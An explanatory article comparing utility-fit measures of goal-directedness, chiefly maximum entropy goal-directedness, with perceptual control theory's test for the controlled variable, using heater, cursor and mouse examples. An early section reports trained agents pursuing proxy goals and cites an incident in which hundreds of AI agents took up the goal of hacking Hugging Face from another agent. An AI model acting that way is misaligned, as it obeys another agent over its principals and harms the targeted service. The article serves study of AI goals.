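# Maximum entropy goal-directedness and other utility-fit measures compared with disturbance tests for goals

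## What are the two ways of testing whether a system has a goal?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts to bring something about, rather than merely affecting the things around it. Work by philosophers, psychologists, engineers and AI researchers has produced two ways of testing for it. One is to assume that the system is pursuing a goal and check how well that assumption predicts what the system does. The other is to disturb whatever the system seems to be bringing about and check whether its actions cancel the disturbance.

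Suppose an observer wants to test whether an electric heater has the goal of keeping a bedroom warm. One way is to log the temperature and when the heater is on, then compare the log with what something that wanted a warm room would have done. The other is to open a window and see whether the heater makes up for the lost heat. She has to open the window herself for this second test, because a log of ordinary days doesn't show how the heater would respond.

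If the heater has a working thermostat, the answer to both questions is yes. But suppose it has a timer instead, which switches it on at six in the morning and off at nine. The house is well insulated and the winter is steady, so the room happens to get cold at about six and, once warm, stays warm until the next morning. The goal of keeping the room warm then predicts the timer heater's behaviour perfectly. Yet if the observer opens the window at noon, the heater stays off and the room goes cold. The observer can't tell the two heaters apart from a week of ordinary weather, but they have different policies. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses its actions given what it observes, which is the temperature for the thermostat heater and the clock for the timer heater.

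### Why the question matters for trained agents

Whether a system has a goal matters little for a heater but more for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, because developers train their policies instead of writing them rule by rule. Training adjusts a policy until it does well in the training situations, and policies with quite different aims may do equally well there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. During training, aiming for the coin and aiming for that place would have produced exactly the same movements.

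Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Unlike in an ordinary failure, the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the problem to proxy goals, which call for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. Situations that expose the proxy are rare in training, so training does little to correct it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar general lemma, that an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent with the wrong one. Researchers also cannot yet reliably predict which goal will emerge, as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges. That paper describes experiments on agents that were trained to seek one object, or two in turn,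 and then given a choice of objects.

An agent may also get goals from sources other than training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, from another AI agent. The same paper treats defining "goal" precisely enough to measure as an open problem. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent optimises and generalises perfectly, everything relevant is observable, and the experimenter can choose the environments. Agents built from language models are unlikely to meet those conditions.

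### The heater in formal terms

Researchers who score goals by prediction write the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the system supposedly prefers. One utility function for the heater might add a point for every hour the room is above 19 degrees. Another might subtract a point for each degree the room is from 20. These are different hypotheses about the heater's goal. If the room is at 27 degrees, the first function gives the full point for that hour, while the second subtracts seven points.

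A Markov decision process is a standard model of a system that acts repeatedly. At each step, the world is in some state and the system chooses an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For the heater, the state might be the room's temperature, the action "on" or "off", and the next state the temperature ten minutes later, which a gust of wind can lower whether the heater is on or off.

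A causal Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and, for every variable, a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. In the thermostat heater's network, an arrow runs from the present temperature to the switch, and arrows run from the present temperature, the switch and the window to the temperature ten minutes later. Temperature appears twice, once for each moment, because the arrows may not form a circle. An intervention, such as opening the window by hand, sets a variable from outside the network. It removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the other variables' tables unchanged. A correlation in observed data can therefore be the opposite of an intervention's effect. Over a year, open windows coincide with warm rooms because people open them on hot days, but opening one in January makes the room colder.

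Control engineers use the related word "disturbance" for an influence on a variable that does not come from the system under study. An experimenter who applies a disturbance on purpose is intervening in this sense.

### Goals that predict

The prediction method goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. The first is to work from its physical state and the laws of nature, which would be hopeless in practice. The second is to work from its program, assuming that each part works as designed, but the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The third is to assume that the computer has certain goals and information and work out the most rational move, which doesn't depend on whether it "really" has desires. Dennett called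 this the intentional stance and pointed out that everyone takes it towards animals. For example, we expect a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another to go for the cheese.

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. He was willing to include, as a very degenerate case, a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. He also raised the obvious objection that the lectern in his lecture room might be a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett replied that the desire adds nothing, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and made up a desire to match. A supposed goal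 therefore has to improve the prediction, not just fit the behaviour.

Turning this into a score requires a measure of predictive success, usually log-probability. A forecaster gives each possible action a probability, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the action that occurred. With natural logarithms, she scores 0 if she was certain of the right action, −0.69 if she gave it a 50% chance and −2.30 if she gave it 10%. Suppose a worn thermostat in a cold room switches the heater on eight times out of ten. A forecaster who gives the heater an 80% chance of coming on averages −0.50, which is better than the −0.69 from guessing at random. A forecaster who gives it 99% averages −0.93, which is worse than guessing, because the two failures in ten lower her average so much.

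Entropy measures how random the behaviour is. It equals minus the average score of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. It is 0.50 for the worn thermostat, 0.69 for a coin flip, and 0 for a thermostat that never fails.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett and uses both quantities. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is roughly the largest average improvement over random guessing that a forecaster can get by supposing that the system has a goal. The forecaster assumes that the system attains a certain level of utility and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG is one of several utility-fit measures, which are based on how well a policy can be predicted by assuming that it optimises some utility function. Anything that can do only one thing, such as the lectern, scores zero on MEG, because a random guess among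 one option is always right.

It does not deal with every made-up goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that any system with outputs can be interpreted as goal-directed, even a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock, so some further principle has to decide which interpretations are meaningful. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Dennett answered this sort of worry by saying that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. That seems right as far as it goes. For a given list of candidate goals, a utility-fit score is as objective as any other statistic, but the analyst still chooses the list.

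The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who described himself as being in Dennett's camp, set a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett 1993). He held that talk of goals is legitimate only when it unites episodes of behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. A stimulus and a response explain all of this behaviour, so attributing a desire for food adds nothing. But if an animal gets food in many different ways, prompted by many different sensations, "it does what will bring it food" may be the only description that covers them all. The thermostat does not meet this condition. Neither a thermostat nor an animal can show such variety if its circumstances never vary, so an observer applying Bennett's condition may have to vary them.

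### Goals that resist

William James made much the same point in 1890, in a parable that the psychologist Marken retells in *The Study of Living Control Systems*. Iron filings move towards a magnet and Romeo moves towards Juliet, and to an onlooker both look equally purposeful. But if a card is put in front of the magnet, the filings stop at the card, whereas if a wall is put in front of Juliet, Romeo changes his path and still reaches her.

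A simple mechanism, negative feedback, is enough to produce this pattern. The system senses a variable, compares it with a reference value (also called the setpoint), and acts to reduce the difference. The action changes the variable that the system senses, forming a loop. The system doesn't need to detect what is disturbing the variable. For example, a thermostat can't detect an open window, only that the room is colder than the dial setting.

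Suppose the heater's output grows in proportion to the gap between the reference value and the room's temperature, and each degree of gap produces nine degrees of warming once the room has settled. The reference value is 20 degrees, and the room would be at 10 without heating. It settles at 19, where the one-degree gap produces nine degrees of warming. If someone opens a window and the unheated temperature drops to 5, the room settles at 18.5, where the gap of 1.5 degrees produces 13.5 degrees of warming. The five-degree disturbance has lowered the room's temperature by half a degree. A heater that always produced nine degrees of warming would also have kept the room at 19 with the window shut, but would have let it fall to 14 with the window open.

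In general the room settles at (G × r + d) / (1 + G), where r is the reference value, d the temperature without heating, and G the loop gain, which is nine in the example. The larger G is, the closer the room stays to r, whatever d is. Marken derives the same limit for control systems in general, and also shows that as the gain grows, the system's action comes to change by about as much as is needed to offset the disturbance. However, engineers cannot raise the gain freely, because a loop with a higher gain has to respond more slowly to work properly.

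The idea that feedback might explain purpose dates from the 1940s. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication, with showing that goal-directedness can be a structural property of a system that senses a gap and acts to close it. It adds that feedback explains how a system keeps to a target once it has one, but not where the target came from. Marken thinks the three wrongly took goal-oriented behaviour as sufficient evidence of purpose, since James's filings show that it is not.

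Marken works within perceptual control theory, which the control engineer William Powers developed from about 1960. The theory treats the behaviour of living things as the control of what they perceive. A controlled variable is one that a system keeps near some value by acting against whatever would change it. The theory's main experimental tool is the test for the controlled variable, in which an experimenter disturbs a quantity and checks whether the system's actions cancel the effect. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, describe how Powers had people hold a cursor steady, or move it at a set speed, while a computer pushed it at random. Participants' joystick movements closely tracked the computer's pushes, and from that match he could work out what each person was trying to do.

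### Two separate literatures

The two methods developed separately. Mansell and Carey trace the disturbance test from nineteenth-century physiology, through Walter Cannon's work on how the body keeps its temperature and blood sugar steady, to Powers and then to studies of baseball fielders, and of rats and cockroaches guarding their food. MEG draws on Dennett's philosophy, the principle of maximum entropy from statistical physics, and inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers a utility function from behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues cite nothing on cybernetics or perceptual control theory. They do acknowledge that MEG scores a policy on-distribution, under the conditions in which it was observed and with no new intervention, a limitation that a disturbance test addresses. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave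 this to future work.

No published study appears to have run both methods on the same agents. The evidence on whether a high utility-fit score goes with resistance to disturbances is therefore indirect, and comes from worked examples, formal results and experiments on closely related questions.

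## How does the test for the controlled variable work?

The test for the controlled variable begins with a guess about which variable a system is controlling. The experimenter works out how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it, applies the disturbance, and measures how far the variable moves. If it moves much less than expected because of the system's actions, she keeps the guess. If it moves as far as expected, she tries another.

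*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes joystick-and-cursor experiments that show each step. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's height on a screen to the sum of the stick's position and a slowly changing random disturbance. In the simplest version, the subject had to keep the cursor level with a row of dots. The subject could see the cursor but not the disturbance. Each run used a different disturbance because a critic had suggested that people were memorising the regular waves Powers used at first.

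### From a guess to a controlled variable

The guessed variable has to be something the experimenter can measure, such as the cursor's height. She also needs to know how the disturbance affects it. This is easy on a screen, where the computer adds the disturbance to the stick's position, so a push of ten units moves the cursor ten units if the stick stays still. For a heated room, she would have to know how much heat escapes through an open window.

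She also has to measure the disturbance separately from its effect. Powers (1990), in *DEMO1*, a tutorial that accompanies a computer program, gives the example of wind in a tree. People usually judge the wind by how much the branches move. But if someone had wired the branches in place, they would stay still even though the wind pushed just as hard. An observer who watched only the branches would conclude that there was no wind, but one with a wind gauge could work out that something was holding them.

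In the cursor experiment, the cursor typically strayed from the row of dots by about 2% of its full range. That alone doesn't show that the subject was responsible, so the test also examines the subject's movements. The stick's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance, with a correlation usually stronger than 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation between the cursor and the disturbance was usually below 0.1. Subjects' hand movements closely matched a disturbance they couldn't see and had almost no relation to the cursor, which they could see. Powers took this as evidence against the usual picture of a stimulus causing a response. A feedback loop would be expected to produce this result, because the hand's movements remove most of the disturbance's effect before it can show up on the screen.

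A stricter check is to change how strongly the actions affect the variable. One exercise in *DEMO1* doubles the effect of the handle on the cursor. Powers reports that people then move the handle half as far and the cursor stays put. If they moved the handle by a fixed amount for each push, they would overshoot, and the cursor would swing as widely as if they had done nothing, but in the opposite direction.

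The system must also be able to sense the variable. When Powers covered the cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject could no longer control it, while covering other cursors on the same screen made no difference. If a system keeps a variable steady without being able to sense it, the system is probably controlling something else that varies with it.

A guess about the controlled variable may need revising even after it passes the test. *Just Following Instructions* (Marken, 2017) describes a task in which people try to keep a coloured disk about a quarter of an inch across while a computer disturbs its size. Six grey disks surround it. While the grey disks stay the same size, people do well, and the coloured disk's size looks like the controlled variable. But when the grey disks grow and shrink, the coloured disk grows and shrinks with them, and in Marken's sample run the error nearly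 triples. A better guess is that people are controlling the disk's size relative to its surroundings, which disturbing the coloured disk alone could not have revealed.

### The stability factor

In a later experiment, Powers put four cursors on the screen, each with its own random disturbance. The same stick moved all four. He asked the subject to pick one and hold it still, then identified it with a "stability factor", S. The formula, as given by Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, is:

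S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

V_obs is the cursor's observed variance, its average squared distance from its mean. V_exp is the variance expected if the stick's movements were unrelated to that cursor's disturbance, which is the variance of the disturbance plus the variance the stick contributes. S is zero if the cursor varies as much as expected, negative if it varies less, and positive if it varies more.

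Suppose a subject is holding cursor A still and ignoring cursor B, and the computer records four moments:

| Moment | Push on A | Stick | Cursor A | Push on B | Cursor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −7 | 3 | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | −10 | 13 | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| 3 | 20 | −23 | −3 | −10 | −33 |
| 4 | −20 | 17 | −3 | −20 | −3 |

Each cursor's position is the push on it plus the stick's position. Every column averages zero, so its variance is the average of its squared values. The pushes on A have a variance of 250 and the stick has a variance of 259, so V_exp is 509. Cursor A's observed variance is only 9, so S is 1 − √(509/9), or about −6.5. For cursor B, V_exp is also 509, but the observed variance is 449, so S is about −0.06.

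Powers's real results resemble these made-up ones. S was typically between −4 and −9 for the cursor the subject was controlling. For the other cursors, it could fall as low as −1 in a short run but came close to zero over ten minutes.

The variance ratio, a simpler measure, is the observed variance divided by the variance expected if nothing opposed the disturbance. It is 0 for full control, 1 for no control, and above 1 if the system amplifies the disturbance. Cursor A's ratio is 9/250, or 0.036. Cursor B's is 449/250, or 1.8, because the stick shakes cursor B while the subject uses it to steady cursor A. Powers's formula includes the stick's effect in V_exp, so B scores near zero. The variance ratio is better for measuring how much a system steadies a variable overall, and Powers's factor is better for testing whether the system's actions oppose a particular disturbance.

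If the stick varies about as much as the disturbance, Powers's scores of −4 and −9 correspond to variance ratios of about 0.08 and 0.02. The thermostat heater with a loop gain of nine would have a ratio of 0.01 for slow changes in the weather, because the room's temperature changes by only a tenth of each disturbance.

Some measures called "stability" use formulas other than Powers's, so a stability of 1 can mean either no control or perfect control. In Marken (2014), *Nature of Control*, stability is expected variation divided by observed variation, which is 1 when there is no control and rises as control improves. Another of Marken's demonstrations uses 1 − (observed variance / expected variance), which is 0 when there is no control and 1 when control is perfect.

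Correlations alone can also identify a controlled variable. In Marken's *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, the user steers one of three cartoon characters around a screen with a mouse that moves all three. Each character has its own disturbance, and the computer identifies the steered character as the one whose movements correlate least with its disturbance.

### Comparing simulated controllers

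Some variables are so closely related that disturbing one also disturbs the other. To tell which one a person is controlling, Marken simulates a controller for each candidate, gives the simulations the same disturbances as the person, and sees which one behaves more like the person.

Each simulation is a feedback loop like the thermostat heater's, except that its output moves only part of the way to its new level at each step. The experimenter adjusts the gain and how fast the output changes to get the best match for each candidate, so that a poor match isn't just the result of bad tuning.

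Marken used this method on two people who had to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down to one side of it. They seemed to be controlling the vertical distance between cursor and target, but they could have been controlling the angle of the line between them. A vertical error of one centimetre tilts that line by about 11 degrees when the horizontal gap is five centimetres, but by only about 3 degrees when the gap is twenty. Someone controlling the angle would therefore respond less to the same error across a wide gap, and would track the target less accurately.

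Both people tracked less accurately as the gap widened. The simulation that controlled the angle reproduced the decline, with an average squared correlation of 0.99 between its accuracy and theirs. The simulation that controlled distance performed about equally well at every gap, and its squared correlation was 0.51.

The distance hypothesis could still hold if people fail to notice small vertical distances across a wide gap. With a threshold for noticing chosen separately for each gap, the distance simulation matched people's overall accuracy as well as an angle simulation with some added noise did. But the distance simulation stayed a steady distance off the target, whereas the angle simulation wandered around it, as the people did. The angle simulation was significantly closer to both people's movements.

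This is strong evidence for angle over distance, though from only two people. It doesn't rule out a third variable that nobody simulated.

### What onlookers see

Without the test, people may be poor judges of what someone is trying to do. Two online demonstrations illustrate this. In *Detection of Intention*, three cars follow a red car along the same path, but only one does so on purpose. The user can't tell which one until she changes the red car's path and sees which car turns to follow it. In *Imitation Game*, the user pushes on several moving agents to find the one that resists.

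*Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) measured how often observers fail to identify what a person is controlling. It used a demonstration from Powers's work in which two people, a volunteer and a demonstrator, hold pens in opposite ends of a knotted pair of rubber bands and draw on a whiteboard. The volunteer has secret instructions to keep the knot over a dot, while the demonstrator moves freely and so keeps pulling the knot away. To hold the knot still, the volunteer has to move by the same amount in the opposite direction, and ends up drawing a mirror image of the demonstrator's line. In the study's video, the volunteer's drawing looks a little like two kangaroos boxing.

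In the first study, about a hundred visitors to university open days watched the 32-second video and wrote down what they thought the volunteer's instructions were. None got it right. Many thought the volunteer was drawing something, copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite. The second study was an online survey that told people there was a knot in the rubber band. Of the 203 respondents who hadn't seen the demonstration before, 26 (13%) gave the right answer. Once the researchers told them the answer, 68% rated it as likely to be correct.

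The third study tested whether people had been looking in the wrong place. The researchers told 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five of the first group and four of the second gave the right answer, a difference well within chance. However, the people told to watch the knot reported watching the pen almost as much (4.3 on a ten-point scale, against 4.8 for the knot). The study therefore shows that asking people to watch the knot doesn't help much, but it leaves open whether watching it steadily would.

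All three studies used the same video, so the exact percentages may not apply to other tasks. The mistake is still instructive because the video contains most of what the test requires. The demonstrator kept disturbing the knot, and anyone could see that it barely moved, but observers did not guess the right variable to check.

Willett and colleagues also simulated the volunteer with a controller whose only goal was to keep the knot in place. Given the demonstrator's movements, the simulation produced movements that correlated 0.98 with the volunteer's. It fit best when its reference position was slightly away from the dot, which the researchers attributed to the volunteer's viewing angle. They concluded that the drawing and the mirroring were both side effects of controlling the knot.

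The simulation shows that controlling the knot is enough to produce the drawing, but it doesn't rule out deliberate mirroring. If the two bands are equally stretchy, keeping the knot on the dot requires the volunteer to stay directly opposite the demonstrator and equally far from the dot, which is also what mirroring requires. The researchers point out that their simulation didn't take the position of the demonstrator's pen as input, but the volunteer could see the pen. They know the volunteer wasn't trying to mirror because they know the instructions. An experimenter who didn't know the instructions could give the volunteer a stiffer band. Someone controlling the knot would then move less than the demonstrator, while someone mirroring would move just as far as before and pull the knot off the dot.

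### Where the test can go wrong

A marble at the bottom of a bowl resists a push without controlling anything, but it looks like a controller if the experimenter expects it to roll away as it would on a flat table. One reply is that her prediction is wrong because it ignores gravity and the curve of the bowl, which help determine where a push sends the marble. If she takes them into account, the marble moves exactly as far as expected and has a variance ratio of 1.

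This works only if the experimenter counts the bowl as part of the surroundings. If she counts it as part of the system, its force on the marble becomes the system's action, the variance ratio falls, and the sensing check is more useful. Moving a thermostat's sensor to another room stops the thermostat from controlling the bedroom's temperature, even though the heater still works. The bowl has no separate sensor to move. The check is harder to apply to a system whose parts the experimenter can't identify.

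A real controller can also fail the test if the disturbance is too strong. Suppose the thermostat's heater can warm the room by at most 15 degrees. It can keep the room above 18 degrees as long as the unheated temperature is above about 3.3. Below that, the heater is at full power, and each further degree of cold lowers the room's temperature by a degree. An experimenter who tested it only in severe cold would measure a variance ratio of 1 and conclude that the heater wasn't controlling the temperature. She should therefore start with small disturbances and report the range over which control holds.

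The speed of the disturbance matters in the same way. Powers kept his disturbance to about 0.2 cycles per second, slow enough for a person to follow. If a disturbance swings regularly back and forth and the system's equal and opposite action comes half a cycle late, the action adds to the disturbance instead of cancelling it. The variable then moves twice as far as it would have without the system, so its variance ratio is 4. The same system might have a ratio near zero for slower disturbances, so a high ratio at one speed doesn't show that the system has no goal.

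Weak control is hard to distinguish from chance. A loop gain of one halves the effect of a slow disturbance, giving a variance ratio of 0.25, but in Powers's short runs, even cursors that the subject was ignoring sometimes had ratios that low. Longer runs help, provided the system keeps the same goal throughout.

Other false results come from variables related to the controlled one. Suppose someone is keeping the area of a rectangle constant by adjusting its width. The rectangle starts as a ten-by-ten square, and the experimenter increases the height to 12. The person reduces the width to 8.33, which keeps the area at 100. The perimeter would have risen from 40 to 44 without this adjustment, but it rises only to 40.67. This is one-sixth of the expected change, or a variance ratio of about 0.03, so the perimeter seems to be under good control too. A larger disturbance makes it easier to tell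 which variable is controlled. If the height increases to 20, the person reduces the width to 5, and the perimeter rises to 50 instead of 60, half the expected change. Someone controlling the perimeter would have let the area change instead.

A reference value needn't be zero or the value the experimenter expects. In *Nature of Control*, the user can choose to hold the cursor an inch to the right of the target. Her average error is then large, but Marken notes that the stability measure still shows good control because it depends on how much the cursor varies, not on where she holds it.

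The test is harder to apply when the reference value moves. If the subject in the earlier example moved cursor A in a deliberate rhythm with a variance of 400, the cursor's total variance would be about 409 and its ratio about 1.6, as if the subject were making the disturbance worse. To deal with this, Powers recorded the subject's rhythm before he turned on the disturbance. Once it was on, the cursor kept to the rhythm and the random movements appeared in the stick. He compared the patterns by eye, which he considered good enough for a demonstration but not for serious work. Correlations can help, since a deliberate rhythm has no systematic relation to a random disturbance. In *DEMO1*, Powers says that correlations identify a cursor moving in a chosen pattern over a series of runs, though not every time.

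The most serious limitation is that the experimenter may never think of the right variable. In the four-cursor experiment, Powers counted at least 16 things a subject could hold constant, including the height of a single cursor, the difference in height between two, and a straight line through three. Suppose the subject keeps cursors 1 and 4 level with each other. The stick moves them in opposite directions, so the subject can close the gap but can't stop them drifting up and down together. If their disturbances are independent and equally large, each cursor's height has a variance ratio of 0.5. An experimenter who tests only heights would find two weakly controlled variables and miss the difference in height, which the subject is controlling almost perfectly. A failed test rules out only one variable under one set of disturbances, so no number of failed tests can show that a system has no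 goal.

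## How does maximum entropy goal-directedness score a policy?

Maximum entropy goal-directedness scores a policy by how much better a forecaster can predict its choices by assuming that the policy has a certain goal. An analyst can compute the score without a disturbance test, given the policy or a record of its choices, a utility function that expresses the supposed goal, and a way to find out how much utility other policies would earn in the same environment.

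The forecaster can't predict a system's behavior from its goal alone, because systems with the same goal can differ in skill. A mouse that wants cheese may get it every time or only slightly more often than chance. So for each attainable level of expected utility, the forecaster uses the probabilities of the most random policy that attains it as her forecasts. She keeps the level that gives the highest average log-probability for the system's actions. MEG is that average minus the average for random guessing.

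### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues explain the measure with a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where the cheese is before going left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

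Several policies would earn 0.6. The mouse could go towards the cheese 80% of the time whichever side it is on, or it could go towards the cheese every time it is on the left and 60% of the time it is on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 and the second an average entropy of 0.34. The first is the most random policy that earns 0.6, so the forecaster uses it.

She gives each move towards the cheese an 80% chance, and her average score is −0.50, the same as that of the forecaster who gave the worn thermostat an 80% chance of coming on. Guessing at random scores −0.69 on average. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. If she had assumed a 90% success rate, her average would have been −0.54. Her average is always highest when she assumes the mouse's actual success rate.

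A mouse that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.02, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.37, and one that always succeeds scores 0.69. Raising the success rate from 99% to 100% adds about as much to the score as raising it from 50% to 67%.

A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores zero. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese half the time, and the most random policy with that success rate is to choose a direction by coin toss. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese therefore doesn't help a forecaster predict which way it will go.

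### The formula

In symbols, the MEG of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/k) ) ]

The sum runs over all the decisions the system makes. At each one, d is the action it takes, s is the information it has, and k is the number of actions available to it. The first logarithm is the forecaster's score and the second is the score from random guessing. E is the average over what happens when the system follows the observed policy π. There is one maximum entropy policy for each attainable expected utility, and the forecasting policy m can be any of them.

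For a single decision, these policies have a simple form:

m(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of action d in situation s, and the denominator sums over all available actions. Such a policy is soft-optimal, meaning that it weights actions exponentially by their expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly expected utility affects the choice of action. When β is zero, the policy is random, and as β grows, the policy approaches always taking the best action. When β is negative, the policy favours worse actions.

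For the mouse, β is ln 2, or about 0.69. Moving towards the cheese has weight exp(ln 2 × 1) = 2 and moving away has weight exp(ln 2 × −1) = 0.5, so the probability of moving towards the cheese is 2/2.5, or 80%. MacDermott and colleagues label this policy with its probability of success, 0.8, although under their notation the label should be its expected utility, 0.6.

### Why the most random policy?

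The idea comes from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart introduced. This method treats the expert whose behaviour it analyses as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomness, as Gleave and Toyer explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The bonus lets the method treat mistakes as random slips, which matters for modelling people. Otherwise, a single mistake would rule out every reward function under which it was a mistake.

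Choosing the most random policy also protects the forecaster from assuming too much. Gleave and Toyer mention a game-theoretic justification, which is that this choice minimises her expected loss if an adversary may pick the true policy from all those that fit what she knows. If all she knows is that the mouse earns 0.6, a forecast of 80% on each side gives her an average score of −0.50 whichever of the possible policies the mouse follows. If she instead forecast the lopsided policy, which never misses cheese on the left, a single miss there would give her a score of minus infinity.

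The entropy is called "causal" because at each step it counts only the randomness of the action, given what the system knows at that moment. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the randomness of the whole course of events would favour actions with uncertain outcomes. A forecaster who did this would expect the mouse to prefer a route where a cat may or may not appear, just because more things could happen there.

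Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert has a goal, while MEG measures the extent to which a system behaves as if it had one.

MEG also differs mathematically from Ziebart's method, which in its original form starts from a list of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the kerb. Ziebart's method finds the most random policy that matches the expert's average on each feature. The weights it gives the features define the utility function, which can only be a weighted sum of those features. MEG requires only that the forecasting policy earn a certain expected utility, so the analyst can use any utility function.

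Researchers also often put a utility function straight into Ziebart's formula. This amounts to fixing β at 1, which makes the result depend on the units of utility. For the mouse that never fails, the forecaster averages −0.13. Doubling the utility function, to 2 for cheese and −2 for none, leaves the preference unchanged but raises her average to −0.018, so the mouse looks more goal-directed. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the same change lowers her average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing.

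### What changes the score and what doesn't

MEG avoids this problem by fitting β separately to each utility function. If the analyst doubles the utilities, the best β halves and the forecasts stay the same. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is the same for U and for a × U + b, as long as a isn't zero. Because a can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it.

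MEG provably lies between zero and the sum of ln k over all the decisions. It can't fall below zero because random guessing is a maximum entropy policy, the one with β = 0. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. If several policies are optimal, they score lower. In the extreme case, a utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes every policy optimal, and they all score zero.

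A third result is that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't affect, even if its actions correlate with the outcomes that function rewards. Suppose the mouse goes right whenever it rains, and we test whether its goal is rain. Every policy the mouse could follow would earn the same utility, so the only forecasting policy is random guessing, and the mouse scores zero.

Gleave and Toyer show that, for a given β, the forecaster's average equals β times the policy's expected utility, minus a term that depends on the environment but not on the policy. For the mouse this is 0.69 × 0.6 − ln 2.5, or −0.50. MEG for a known utility function therefore depends on a policy only through its expected utility. The lopsided mouse, which never misses cheese on the left and finds it 60% of the time on the right, also scores 0.19. A forecaster who knew its habits could gain 0.36 over guessing,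 but the extra gain is unrelated to how much cheese the mouse gets.

### Why raw scores are hard to compare

Scores add up over decisions. The mouse with the 80% success rate scores a total of 1.9 over ten separate choices, well above the 0.69 that a perfect mouse scores on one. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and longer tasks give more opportunity to collect evidence. A score of 0.69 means that the observed choices are typically twice as likely under the goal hypothesis as under random choice. Adding scores makes sense for measuring evidence, but a higher total on a longer task doesn't show that one agent is more goal-directed than another.

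Dividing each score by its upper limit would give the perfect mouse 100% and the other 28%, no matter how many choices they face. Scores from different tasks still wouldn't always be comparable, because even an optimal policy scores below the limit when there are several equally good ways to succeed.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a scale that does not grow with the length of the task. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could have achieved by fully using its abilities, which the experimenters measure separately. Random behaviour scores 0 and full use of abilities scores 1. An agent that does worse than random gets a negative score, and a score above 1 means the experimenters underestimated the agent's abilities.

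The two measures treat weak abilities differently. Suppose the mouse can't see the cheese and relies on smell, which points the right way 80% of the time. If it always follows the smell, it is doing as well as it can and scores 1 on the second measure. Its MEG depends on what the analyst lists as the mouse's information. The score is 0.19 if she lists the cheese's position, but 0.69 if she lists the smell, because following the smell is then the only optimal policy.

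### Computing the score

Most tasks involve a series of decisions, and the value of an action depends on what the system will do later. MacDermott and colleagues compute the forecasting policies for a Markov decision process with Ziebart's soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. At the last step, the value Q of an action is just the utility to expect from it. At each earlier step t it is

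Q_t(d | s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(d′ | s′)) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the sum covers the actions available there. The forecasting policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × Q). Ordinary planning uses the value of the best next action instead of the logarithm. The logarithm gives a "soft" maximum, which is somewhat higher when several actions are nearly as good as the best.

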